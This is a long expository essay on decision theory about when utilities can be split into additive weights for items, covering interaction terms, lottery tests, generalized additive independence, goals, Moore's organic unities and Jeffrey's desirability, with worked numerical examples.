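The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had raised a question about probability that has the same structure. Suppose someone ranks events by how likely they are, and adding the same further outcomes to two events never changes which of them is likelier. De Finetti conjectured that some assignment of probabilities always produces the ranking. For outcomes read desirable items, and for probabilities read weights, and the question is whether preferential independence guarantees weights for discrete items. With up to four items it does. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of the sets of five items for which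 it doesn't. As van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, present it, the ranking contains these comparisons, where > means "better than":

{a, b} > {c}
{a, c} > {b, d}
{b, c} > {a, e}
{d, e} > {a, b, c}

If the items had weights, the weights on the left of each line would add up to more than those on the right, so the left total over all four lines would also be greater. But a, b and c each occur twice on each side, and d and e occur once on each side, so the two totals must be equal. Therefore, no such weights exist.

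These comparisons also fit into a complete ranking that passes the independence test, though this is less obvious. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) describes a general method for building such rankings. To apply it here, give a, b, c, d and e the weights 4, 5, 9, 8 and 10. All four comparisons are then ties, and the only other ties come from adding the same items to both sides of one of them. Let the ranking follow the total weights wherever they differ, and break the ties in the direction shown above. A slight change in the weights could break any three of the four ties in this direction, but no change could break all four that way.

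Suppose the agent at first knows only a, b, c and d. Its ranking passes the independence test, so it has weights, as every such ranking of four items does. Then the agent discovers e. It keeps all its old preferences and still never reverses a preference when the same item is added to both sides. Yet there may now be no set of weights that fits its ranking of the five items.

In 1964, the logician Dana Scott stated the missing condition in a convenient form. Suppose two lists contain the same number of sets, every item occurs as often in one list as in the other, and each set in the first list is paired with one in the second. The condition is that the set from the first list must not be at least as good in every pair and strictly better in some pair. Preferential independence is the special case with lists of length two. If A were better than B, but B with C added were better than A with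 C added, then the lists A, B ∪ C and B, A ∪ C would violate the condition. The four comparisons above violate it with lists of length four.

A ranking of the sets of finitely many items has additive weights exactly when it satisfies Scott's condition for lists of every length. Fishburn's proof of a similar theorem shows where the condition comes from. It turns each preference into an inequality between sums of unknown weights. Either these inequalities have a common solution, which gives the weights, or some of them, repeated as needed, add up to a contradiction. Fishburn recommends testing for additivity by writing someone's preferences as inequalities and looking for a solution, or by trying to construct a violation.

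With more items, violations can be harder to find. Conder and Slinko count the distinct comparisons needed to show that no weights fit a ranking. Four are enough for any such ranking of five items, and five are enough for six items. Fishburn had conjectured that the number is always one less than the number of items, but Conder and Slinko found rankings of seven items in which every contradiction needs at least seven comparisons.

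I find Scott's condition much less compelling than independence as a demand on a reasonable agent. Someone who violates independence changes how they rank two sets because of an item that both sets contain. But someone with the preferences Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg describe can defend each comparison by itself, and a problem appears only when an observer adds up four comparisons between different worlds. An agent whose items have fixed weights will satisfy Scott's condition, but this is a weak argument that items should have fixed weights.

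Discrete items are easier to weigh if some other features vary continuously. A feature is "solvable" if the agent can adjust it to compensate exactly for changes elsewhere. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, the classical theorems still hold when only three features are solvable, or only two if preferences satisfy a cancellation condition as well as independence. So if income, leisure and living space are solvable, and every group of features is independent, a handshake can have a definite weight even though handshakes come only in whole numbers.

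### The test with lotteries

Lotteries provide a more direct test, which needs neither continuity nor a third feature. Offer the agent an even chance of both items or neither, and compare this with an even chance of one item or the other. Both lotteries give a 50 per cent chance of each item, and they differ only in how the items go together. If the agent is indifferent, then

½u(both) + ½u(neither) = ½u(a only) + ½u(b only).

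When each item has its own weight and u(neither) is 0, u(both) is the sum of the utilities of having each item alone, so each item adds the same amount with or without the other.

The listener from the previous section, who values music more when the players are in the room, fails this test. An even chance of a concert or silence has an expected utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5, while an even chance of a recording or silent players has an expected utility of (7 + 1)/2 = 4.

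The same test works for features with many levels, and it is enough to fix one combination and compare the others with it. Fishburn's example is a bridge whose cost and completion time are uncertain. Take $100 million and four years as the fixed combination. For any other cost x and time y, one lottery gives an even chance of ($100 million, 4 years) or (x, y), and the other an even chance of ($100 million, y) or (x, 4 years). If the planner is indifferent every time, utility is the sum of a term for cost and a term for time. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), following a proof that Fishburn published in 1965, constructs the terms explicitly. With x* and y* as the fixed levels, they are

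f₁(x) = u(x, y*) − u(x*, y*) and f₂(y) = u(x*, y),

and the indifference guarantees that they add up to u(x, y). For three or more features, the agent must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give every level of each feature, taken separately, the same probability. This condition is known as additive independence.

An agent can satisfy Debreu's conditions and still fail this test. Suppose that (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) represents an agent's preferences between lotteries as well as between bundles it is sure to get. Having neither good is worth 1, one unit of either is worth 2, and one unit of each is worth 4. The agent prefers an even chance of both or neither, worth 2.5, to an even chance of one or the other, worth 2. Someone who dreads ending up with nothing might have the opposite preference. So item weights that represent choices between sure bundles may not represent choices between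 lotteries.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa (1976), in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describe what remains possible under a weaker condition. A group of features is utility independent of the rest if the agent's ranking of lotteries over the group, with the other features fixed, is the same at every level of those others. If this holds for every group, utility is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

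1 + k·u(x) = (1 + k·k₁·u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + k·kₙ·uₙ(xₙ)).

Here u runs from 0, when every feature is at its worst level, to 1, when every feature is at its best, and each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1 over the levels of its own feature. The constant kᵢ is the utility of a world with feature i at its best and all the others at their worst. Setting every feature to its best level gives an equation for k:

1 + k = (1 + k·k₁) × … × (1 + k·kₙ).

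If the kᵢ add up to 1, then k is 0 and utility is additive.

On a scale from silence at 0 to a concert at 1, the listener's utility is 0.7 for music alone and 0.1 for the players alone, which makes k about 2.86. Adding music then multiplies 1 + k·u by 3, whether or not the players are there, so music's contribution is constant as a factor. Adding the players multiplies it by about 1.29. This isn't a strong result for two all-or-nothing items, because the formula fits any listener who always welcomes both. Applying the formula to more features is a substantial claim, because the one number k has to account for how all of them combine. The next section covers functions with a separate term for each interaction.

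### How to find the weights, and what they mean

Additive functions are popular partly because they make it easy to ask people what they care about. *Factored Utility*, a section of a textbook on artificial agents, puts an additive function into a standard form,

u = w₁u₁(x₁) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ),

in which each uᵢ is 0 at the worst level of its feature and 1 at the best, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. To find wᵢ, take two worlds that differ only in feature i, one with its worst level and one with its best. The difference in utility is the weight. In an additive function it makes no difference which levels the other features have, as long as they are the same in both worlds.

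In practice, we can find the weights by asking about trade-offs. Suppose flats A and B mark the ends of the range for each feature, so that rents run from £600 to £800. We ask the tenant what rent would make a central flat exactly as good as a suburban flat of the same size at £600, and the tenant says £1,000. The better location is therefore worth £400 a month, which is twice as much as the full £200 range in rent if every £100 counts equally. A similar question about size also gives £400. These answers match Schwarz's first table, in which the gap between the flats is 4 points for location, 4 for size and 2 for cost. Dividing each gap by the total of 10 gives weights of 0.4 for location, 0.4 for size and 0.2 for cost.

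The questions must include the condition that everything else stays fixed. Schwarz observes that a tenant might not be glad to hear they will rent a 200-square-metre flat, because the news suggests a high rent and a bad location. The tenant's answer would then reflect their beliefs about the housing market as well as how much they value space.

The cost weight of 0.2 applies to a range of £200, so it doesn't show that the tenant cares twice as much about location as about money. Suppose a flat at £1,000 comes on the market. The range of rents doubles, the gap for cost rises from 2 points to 4, and each of the three weights becomes one third, though the tenant's preferences haven't changed. If we kept the old weights and stretched the cost scale to cover the new range, every £100 would count for half as much as before. A central flat at £1,000 would then seem clearly better than an equally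 large suburban one at £600, although the tenant has told us that they are equally good.

Units cause the same confusion in a simpler way. On the tenant's original scale, rent counts for 1 point per £100, or 0.01 points per pound. Asking how much weight rent has without giving an amount is like asking how heavy flour is. The question about firm handshakes also needs an amount, because adding one handshake to a world is different from adding a lifetime of them.

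A newly discovered feature changes these weights even if all the old preferences stay the same. Suppose the tenant learns that some flats have a roof garden, and that a garden is worth 5 points in any flat. With rents again between £600 and £800, the total of the gaps rises from 10 to 15, and the weight of location falls from 0.4 to about 0.27. A central flat is still worth £400 a month more than a suburban one, so the lower weight doesn't mean that the tenant cares less about location.

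## When the value of an item depends on what comes with it

The roof garden was worth 5 points in any flat, but the value of many things depends on what comes with them. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, imagines someone who wants vanilla ice cream. A friend offers to provide it if they eat a dill pickle first. This plan would get them the ice cream, but it isn't very good, because ice cream is much less enjoyable after a pickle.

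To put numbers on the case, suppose that having neither is worth 0, ice cream alone 5, the pickle alone 1, and the pickle followed by the ice cream 2. If each had a weight of its own, the two together would be worth 6. The interaction is the gap between that sum and the actual value:

u(both) − u(ice cream) − u(pickle) + u(neither) = 2 − 5 − 1 + 0 = −4.

We add u(neither) back because the two subtractions remove the starting value twice. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a paper on explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, gives the same expression for any function of two yes-or-no variables.

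The ice cream adds 5 without the pickle and 2 − 1 = 1 with it. The pickle adds 1 by itself but subtracts 3 when ice cream follows, so even someone who likes pickles would rather skip the pickle in that case.

Interactions can also be positive. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) describes an agent who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. Health and wealth together are worth 2 more than the sum of their separate values. Like the listener with music and players, this agent prefers lotteries in which the two tend to come together.

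Other interactions reverse a preference. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) gives an example in which examiners mark students out of 100 in mathematics, physics and languages, and pay special attention to science. Among students with 40 in mathematics, they may rank one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages above one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. Among students with 80 in mathematics, they may prefer the one who is better at languages, because both have already shown some ability in science. No additive function can represent both rankings.

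### Single, pairwise and higher terms

We can split any utility function over sets of items into a starting value, a term for each item, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the items together. If m(T) is the term for a group of items T, then

u(S) = the sum of m(T) over every group T contained in S,

where the groups include the empty one, whose term is the starting value. To recover the term for a group, take the utility of the whole group, subtract the utilities of all the groups with one item fewer, add those with two items fewer, and continue with alternating signs:

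m(T) = the sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · u(R) over every group R contained in T.

Here |T| is the number of items in T. The formula gives single terms of 5 for the ice cream and 1 for the pickle, and a pairwise term of −4 for the two together.

Pairwise terms may not be enough. Suppose that a glass of water is worth nothing by itself, and nothing extra when it comes with only ice cream or only a pickle. Drunk between the two, it washes away the taste of the pickle and brings the total back up to 6. The term for all three items is then

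6 − (2 + 5 + 1) + (5 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 4.

Water has no weight and doesn't interact with either food alone, but it adds 4 to this meal. An observer who had tested water only alone and in pairs would have concluded that it had no value.

In *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains* (2008), Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues call a utility function k-additive if every term for a group of more than k items is zero. Additive functions are 1-additive, and the pickle case is 2-additive. Chevaleyre and colleagues expect small values of k to be enough in many applications, because agents find it hard to estimate what a large bundle is worth beyond the value of its smaller parts.

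That argument concerns what agents can estimate, but some preferences that are easy to state have large higher-order terms. Someone who wants exactly one dog assigns 1 to having any single dog and 0 to having none or several. The pairwise terms are then −2, the terms for three dogs are 3, and if ten dogs are on offer, the term for all ten is −10. Chevaleyre and colleagues use a function of this form to show that a list of bundles can be much shorter than a list of interactions.

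Interactions also make it harder to improve a collection step by step. Chevaleyre and colleagues study agents who trade indivisible goods and can pay one another. If everyone's utility is additive, trades of one good at a time eventually reach the allocation with the highest total utility. With pairwise terms, they may not. Suppose one agent is indifferent to all the goods, and the other values one particular good at 1 but loses 1 for each other good it holds with that one. If the first agent has that good and the second has all the others, the total utility is 0, and only swapping all the goods at once raises it.

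The terms in the formula are unique once we choose which world counts as the one with nothing in it. Suppose everyone in a household gets a pickle before dessert, and we treat being spared the pickle as an item. The starting value is now 1, the utility of the pickle alone. Ice cream has a weight of 1, being spared the pickle has a weight of −1, and the two have an interaction of +4. Ice cream without a pickle comes to 1 + 1 − 1 + 4 = 5, as before. The agent's preferences are the same in both descriptions, but the weight of ice cream is 5 in one and 1 in the other. When items interact, an item's weight therefore depends on the starting world.

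### Keeping only the interactions that matter

Most pairs of things probably don't interact much. In 1967, Peter Fishburn described how a utility function can keep some interactions and drop the rest. Bacchus and Grove later named his condition for doing this generalized additive independence.

Consider a diner who cares how the wine goes with the main course and how it goes with the dessert, but not how the main course goes with the dessert. The diner's utility has the form

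u(wine, main, dessert) = f(wine, main) + g(wine, dessert).

With ten choices for each part of the meal, there are 1,000 possible meals, but specifying the two functions takes only 200 numbers. The groups of features may overlap. In this example, wine belongs to both.

Lotteries can test for this structure too. Suppose the wine is red. One lottery gives an even chance of steak followed by cheese or fish followed by cake. The other gives an even chance of steak followed by cake or fish followed by cheese. Each pairing of wine with a main course, and of wine with a dessert, has the same probability in both lotteries, so this diner must be indifferent between them. Fishburn proved that a utility function splits into terms for a given list of groups exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every combination within each group the same probability. The choice of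 groups determines how strict this condition is. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), the condition covers everything from additive functions to functions with no internal structure.

Bacchus and Grove show how to draw such a function as a graph. Each feature is a point, and a line joins two features if the agent cares how they are correlated even when every other feature is fixed. The diner's graph has lines from wine to the main course and from wine to dessert, but none between the main course and dessert, so once the wine is settled, the diner can judge them separately. They prove that every utility function has a graph that shows exactly these independences, and that the function can be written as a sum of terms read off the graph. There is one term for each group of features that are all joined to one another, counting only groups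 that are not part of a larger such group.

The graph can hide the fact that features interact only in pairs. If each pair of the meal's three parts interacts but there is no three-way interaction, the lines still form a triangle, which is read as a single function of all three features. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), which is about negotiations over many linked issues, avoids this by putting weights on the connections. An ordinary line carries a pairwise term, and a "hyper-edge" joining three or more points carries a higher-order term. A triangle without a hyper-edge then represents only pairwise interactions.

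We can't read the diner's preferences from f or g alone. Suppose f(red, steak) = 10 and f(white, steak) = 5. If we subtract 5 from every value of f with red wine, add 5 to every value with white, and make the opposite changes to g, the utility of every meal stays the same, but now f(red, steak) = 5 and f(white, steak) = 10. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, use this kind of shift to show that the separate terms have no meaning of their own. Grabisch and Labreuche give an example in which utility rises with every feature although one of the terms falls.

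Fishburn's remedy was to choose a default outcome, such as the restaurant's set menu, and to express everything in terms of whole meals. If m⁰ and d⁰ are the main course and dessert on the set menu, then

u(w, m, d) = u(w, m, d⁰) + u(w, m⁰, d) − u(w, m⁰, d⁰).

Each number on the right is the utility of a meal the diner could order. The defender of world states has a point here, because the terms get their meaning from the utilities of complete outcomes. But people find it hard to compare outcomes with more than a handful of features. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore ask most of their questions about one group at a time, with the features that interact with it held at their defaults. The remaining features can take any levels without affecting the answers. They still need to ask a few questions about complete outcomes to put all the groups on one scale.

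### Worlds alike in all other respects

Someone may want firm handshakes, other things being equal, without being able to say how much they want them. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) uses such "ceteris paribus" preferences to explain what a goal is. The paper is about planning programs, which search for actions that bring about a stated condition, such as a hungry monkey having bananas.

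Having a goal can't mean preferring every world in which it is achieved to every world in which it isn't. The monkey might get its bananas only after a long delay, or slip on a peel along the way. Haddawy and Hanks (1998) show in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* that always choosing the plan most likely to achieve a goal maximizes expected utility only if utility has one value whenever the goal is achieved and a lower one whenever it isn't. An agent with that utility function wouldn't care how much fuel a plan used.

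Wellman and Doyle judge a feature by comparing worlds that differ only in that feature. The feature is a goal if adding it never makes a world worse, whatever the other features are, and a strict goal if it also makes at least one world better. In Pollock's case, ice cream is a strict goal because it adds 5 without the pickle and 1 with it. The pickle is not a goal, because it adds 1 without the ice cream but subtracts 3 with it. The value of a goal can therefore depend on the other features, as long as they never make it harmful.

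Whether a feature is a goal can depend on which other features we list. Wellman and Doyle consider a person who prefers to stay out of the rain, prefers a dog without fleas, and prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise. If the features are raincoat, rain and fleas, wearing a raincoat is not a goal. But it becomes one if we replace rain with two other features, "wearing a raincoat while not in the rain" and "not wearing one while not in the rain". On a dry day exactly one of these is true, so putting on a raincoat always changes them both. We can then hold the other features fixed only on wet days, when the person prefers to wear the raincoat.

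For such cases, Wellman and Doyle suggest restricting the goal to wet days, building the exception into it ("either out of the rain or wearing a raincoat"), or finding a deeper goal, such as being dry. Being dry seems the best description, since it explains why raincoats matter in the rain and would also apply to an umbrella, even if the person had never seen one.

Goals leave the ranking of worlds incomplete. If two worlds are otherwise alike and one achieves every goal the other does, it is at least as good. But if one world has ice cream and another has a clean dog, the goals don't determine which is better. Wellman and Doyle note that some planning researchers fill this gap by giving each goal a constant increment of utility, and they object that this goes far beyond what people ordinarily mean by a goal. The same objection applies to the forum's question about handshakes. If someone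 prefers firm handshakes, other things being equal, we know that a firm handshake makes a world better but not by how much, and the amount may vary from world to world.

### What one more item costs

Suppose a utility function covers ten items that a world either has or lacks, and the agent discovers an eleventh. The number of new values the agent has to supply depends on which interactions between items the function allows.

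| Kind of function | Numbers for 10 items | Numbers for 11 items | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| With pairwise terms | 56 | 67 | 11 |
| Unrestricted | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

With an additive function, the agent only has to set a weight for the new item. With pairwise terms, it also has to set a term for the new item paired with each of the ten old ones. With an unrestricted function, it has to assign a utility to 1,024 new worlds, one for each old world with the item added.

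In every row the old numbers can stay the same, because all the new terms drop out of worlds that lack the new item. This assumes that the old worlds did lack it. If the item was there all along and nobody had noticed, the old numbers include its effects. For example, a diner who has only ever eaten salted food might give potatoes a weight of 4. When he first hears of cooking without salt, he may find that unsalted potatoes are worth 1 and that the other 3 in his original weight came from their interaction with the salt.

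An agent can't store a separate value, or a place in a ranking, for every state of the world. Pollock points out that 300 yes-or-no features allow about 10^90 states, and he cites an estimate that the universe contains 10^78 elementary particles. He proposes that an agent store values for simple features and assume that these values add up, with a separate entry for each combination known to be an exception. The database would have an entry for ice cream, one for a pickle, and one for ice cream after a pickle, which overrides the other two. He estimates that if most features are independent, an agent would need only about 300 entries for 150 features that matter.

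If two exceptions overlap, the agent must count the shared part only once. Suppose chocolate cake is worth 6, but only 3 after a pickle, so that the pickle and the cake together are worth 4. For a meal of the pickle and both desserts, Pollock's rule adds the values of the two stored combinations and subtracts the value of the pickle, which is in both: 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. If the two desserts don't affect each other, the formula for interactions gives the same answer, because the single terms (5, 6 and 1) and the pairwise terms (−4 and −3) also add up to 5.

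For a new item, this method starts on the top row of the table and moves down only as far as experience requires. Pollock justifies the starting assumption by comparing it with ordinary reasoning about causes. If eating ice cream normally causes enjoyment, we expect it to do so even when something else is added to the situation, unless we know of something that interferes. The assumption is sensible for a handshake but risky for a new medicine, which may be harmless alone but dangerous with an old one. Someone who relies on the assumption won't find the missing entry until they try the two medicines together or learn how they interact.

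Pollock also has a rule that an agent who knows nothing relevant about a thing should value it at zero until there is reason to think otherwise. A hunter-gatherer following this rule would initially value category theory at zero.

### Wholes, parts and their values

Philosophers have argued about interactions in the value of a whole life or world, often without reference to anybody's preferences. They are asking about intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains as the value something has "in itself" or "for its own sake".

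G. E. Moore held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we must not assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. His best-known example is the appreciation of something beautiful. He thought a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness has little value too, but awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal.

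Moore distinguished the value a thing has "on the whole" from the value it has "as a whole". The value on the whole is the total, which equals the value as a whole plus the values of the parts. When there are two parts, the value as a whole is therefore the interaction term. Moore also held that a part keeps the same intrinsic value wherever it occurs, but Jonathan Dancy and others have argued that this value can change with context. In Pollock's example, Moore's view corresponds to 5 + 1 − 4 and Dancy's to 1 + 1. The total is 2 either way, so we can't tell from an agent's choices which view is right.

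Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) gives another argument against addition. Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If killing seems no worse than letting die in one such pair, they conclude that the difference never matters in itself. Kagan objects that this follows only if the factor makes the same difference everywhere, as it would if the moral status of an act were a sum of separate contributions. Factors might combine in some other way. For example, pushing an attacker into a pit in self-defence may be no worse than failing to warn him about it, though the same difference would matter a great deal if he were innocent. Self-defence would then multiply the moral weight of that difference by zero.

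Kagan's argument applies equally to anyone who compares a world with a firm handshake to one without and takes the difference in value to be the weight of handshakes, because the comparison measures the handshake's effect only in that world. The argument doesn't rule out every additive theory, since a defender can replace "killing" with "killing someone who is not attacking you", much as Wellman and Doyle replace raincoats with being dry. But each replacement puts an interaction inside the description of a factor, and with enough of them the list of factors is hardly simpler than a list of whole cases.

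Paul Weirich defends a weaker claim than additivity. He argues that intrinsic utility, an agent's evaluation of an outcome for its own sake, is compositional, meaning that the utilities of the parts determine the utility of the whole. If so, replacing a part with an equally good one never changes the value of the whole. His argument starts from the norm that an ideal agent who is intrinsically indifferent between the consequences of two options should also be indifferent between the worlds those options would produce. If outcomes get equal utilities whenever the agent is indifferent between them, then two options whose consequences have the same utility lead to worlds with the same utility. A world's utility therefore depends on the consequences only through their utility.

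This argument does not require the utilities to be added. With the multiplicative function (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) from the previous section, the values of the parts also determine the value of the whole.

Compositionality can still fail if we choose the parts badly. Suppose a biscuit is worth 5 alone, just like the ice cream, and a pickle is worth 1. The pickle spoils the ice cream but not the biscuit, so the biscuit and the pickle together are worth 6, whereas the ice cream and the pickle are worth 2. The parts have the same values in both cases, so those values can't determine the value of the whole. Weirich's norm avoids this problem because it applies to everything that follows from an option, including how the ice cream tastes after the pickle. The norm is very useful in making decisions because it lets an agent compare options without evaluating the rest of the world, but it doesn't give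 the ice cream, or a handshake, a value that the agent can reuse in other worlds.

### Novelty and variety

One participant in the forum thread answered the question about hunter-gatherers and new discoveries by proposing to assign value directly to "novelty" and "variety". A utility function can do this, but not by giving weights to single items, because variety is a property of a collection and an item's novelty depends on what came before it.

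Suppose someone spends each of two evenings at a concert or a dinner. Either is worth 5 to them, and variety is worth an extra 2 if the evenings differ. Two concerts are worth 10, and a concert and a dinner are worth 12. A concert on the second evening adds 5 after a concert and 7 after a dinner, so the bonus is an interaction between the evenings. With more evenings, variety can also require terms that involve three or more evenings at once. For example, the number of different activities over three evenings is 3, minus 1 for each pair of evenings that are the same, plus 1 if all three are the same.

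The defender of handshakes objected that random noise is novel too. Turning the digits of a transcendental number such as π into musical notes, or having a simple program produce endless new sequences, would provide more novelty than any composer could, but hardly anyone would want to listen to the result. The participant replied that continuous noise is monotonous, and that variety was only one value among several, alongside good music, food and other pleasures.

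Both parts of the reply are sound, but they show how much the word "variety" leaves unspecified. Two stretches of noise differ at almost every note, yet sound alike to a listener. A utility function that rewards variety therefore needs a measure of how similar things seem to the person, and that measure includes much of what the person notices and enjoys. The function must also limit the reward. If noise earns a novelty bonus of 2 and a familiar song is worth 5, the person prefers the song, but a bonus that grew without limit could eventually outweigh every song. The participant appealed to diminishing returns and boredom to prevent this.

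The objector also argued that anything a person can recognize as novel was predictable, and so wasn't really new. This seems mistaken, because recognizing something as new only requires comparing it with what one remembers, which a person can do without having foreseen it.

A taste for novelty would lead the hunter-gatherer to give category theory a small positive starting value instead of Pollock's zero, which may be enough reason to sit through a first lesson. But an unfamiliar board game would get the same bonus if it were equally new to him, so novelty gives him no reason to choose one over the other. The bonus also shrinks as he learns. If he still values category theory after a hundred lessons, that value must come from another part of his utility function or from a new term.

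## Assigning value to propositions instead of worlds

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), can answer the forum's question about firm handshakes without fixed weights or a ranking of whole worlds. In his theory, the proposition "there is a firm handshake" has both a probability and a value of its own, which he called its desirability. Its desirability is how welcome the news would be if a colleague told you that tomorrow's meeting will begin with a firm handshake, and said nothing else about the meeting.

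Most propositions can be true in better and worse ways, and desirability averages over them. Split a proposition A into two incompatible cases, A₁ and A₂, exactly one of which holds if A is true. Then

des(A) = (P(A₁) × des(A₁) + P(A₂) × des(A₂)) / P(A).

Dividing by P(A) turns the two probabilities into probabilities given A, so the desirability of A is the utility the agent expects if A is true.

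Suppose that all you care about in the meeting is whether you and your new business partner will trust each other. Trust is worth 10 and its absence 0. You think trust is 80 per cent likely given a firm handshake and 40 per cent likely without one. Then

des(firm handshake) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8,
des(no firm handshake) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

You would get the same 8 by splitting the proposition differently. Suppose two thirds of firm handshakes happen at formal meetings, where 90 per cent go with trust, and the rest at informal ones, where 60 per cent do. The two cases have desirabilities of 9 and 6, and ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 6 = 8. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, count this as an advantage over Savage's theory, in which the agent has to describe consequences in full detail. If the description omits something the agent cares about, Savage's rule may recommend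 a different act than it would with the full description.

### Why desirability is not a weight

The handshake has a desirability of 8, which is 4 more than that of its absence, but it adds nothing to the value of any world. With or without a handshake, a world is worth 10 if it has trust and 0 if it doesn't. An additive utility function for this agent therefore gives trust a weight of 10 and the handshake a weight of 0. Treating the 4 as a weight and adding it to the 10 would count part of the value of trust twice, the same mistake the tenant made by scoring both the location and the commute.

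If the handshake did have a weight w of its own, the gap between the two desirabilities would be

w + 10 × (0.8 − 0.4) = w + 4.

Someone who slightly enjoys a firm grip, with w = 1, has a gap of 5. Someone who finds it painful, with w = −4, has a gap of 0 and is indifferent between news of a firm handshake and news of a limp one. An observer can therefore infer the weight from the gap only if they also know what else the agent expects to come with a handshake. A ceteris paribus preference compares worlds that differ only in the handshake, whereas a comparison of desirabilities lets everything else vary as the agent expects. This is also why the tenant might be sorry to hear that they will rent a 200-square-metre flat.

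A proposition's desirability can change while your values stay the same. If you learn that wary people grip hard to hide their wariness, you may lower the probability of trust given a firm handshake to 30 per cent. The desirability of a firm handshake then drops to 3, below that of no firm handshake, although you value trust as much as before.

We can choose the zero of this scale, as with other cardinal scales. Bradley and Stefánsson give a desirability of 0 to the proposition that is sure to be true, so that good news is positive and bad news is negative. If firm handshakes happen at half of all meetings, a meeting you know nothing about is worth 6, and on the new scale a firm handshake is worth +2 and its absence −2. If they happen at three quarters of meetings, you expect more from a meeting, so the figures are +1 and −3.

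Something can be good news without giving you a good reason to bring it about. If people grip firmly because they already trust you, persuading your partner to grip harder won't produce any trust. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses a standard example in which you and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily. You get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You think so alike that your choices have, say, a 90 per cent probability of matching. In Jeffrey's theory, acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Most people conclude that you should be nasty, and Broome accepts that this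 may be a cogent objection to the theory as a guide to decisions. He defends it as a theory of valuation, since you would have good reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nicely.

### Doing without complete worlds

In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out the conditions a ranking of propositions must meet for Jeffrey's numbers to exist. He assumed that every proposition except the impossible one can be split into two more specific ones, each of which is also possible. Broome illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp is. A swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, so the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely drowning is. Under Bolker's assumption, such splitting never ends, so no proposition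 describes a single complete world and no outcome has a utility independent of the agent's beliefs.

The ranking must be complete, free of cycles and continuous, and it must meet two further conditions. One is the averaging condition, which applies to incompatible propositions A and B. If A is better than B, "A or B" must rank strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" must be as good as each.

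The other condition, impartiality, makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three things has happened: your aunt has sent you £100, your uncle has sent you £100, or your boiler has broken. The two gifts are equally welcome. If you would rather hear "my aunt has sent money or the boiler has broken" than "my uncle has sent money or the boiler has broken", you must think your aunt is more likely to have sent money, because that makes the boiler a less probable explanation of the news. Impartiality requires that if the two gifts come out as equally probable in one such test, they do so in every test whose third proposition is better or worse than the gifts and incompatible with both. Broome admits that this condition is hard to justify without presupposing the averaging formula it is supposed to help establish, but points out that one of Savage's postulates has the same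 defect.

Neither condition involves lotteries. To measure utility with lotteries, we have to imagine attaching any outcome to any chance event, even when the event could not cause the outcome. Broome's example is a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them, and Jeffrey regarded this as the theory's main advantage.

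The disadvantage is that the agent's preferences determine the numbers less tightly. Bolker proved that new desirabilities and probabilities represent the same ranking as the old ones exactly when

des′(A) = (a × des(A) + b) / (c × des(A) + d),
P′(A) = P(A) × (c × des(A) + d),

where ad − bc is positive, c × des(A) + d is positive for every proposition A, and the new probabilities add up to one. If c is 0, this reduces to the familiar choice of zero and unit. Otherwise the probabilities change as well.

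In the trust example, the desirability of any proposition is ten times the probability of trust given that proposition. If we halve the odds of trust throughout, they fall from 4:1 to 2:1 given a firm handshake, and from 2:3 to 1:3 without one. The desirabilities fall from 8 and 4 to about 6.7 and 2.5. Halving the odds never changes which of two propositions makes trust more likely, so the ranking of propositions stays the same. But a firm handshake was four fifths of the way up from distrust to trust, and it is now only two thirds of the way up. Alice's choices between lotteries over books fixed such a ratio, but preferences among propositions don't fix it unless desirability is unbounded both above and below. In that case c has to be 0, and only the zero and unit remain free.

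### How desirability fits into Savage's model

In Savage's model, a state alone doesn't determine what the agent gets. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, connect his model to Jeffrey's by holding one act fixed. Each state then has a definite consequence, so an event, which is a set of states, can have a desirability. It is the expected utility of the consequences given the event:

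des(E) = the sum of u(c) × P(c given E) over all consequences c.

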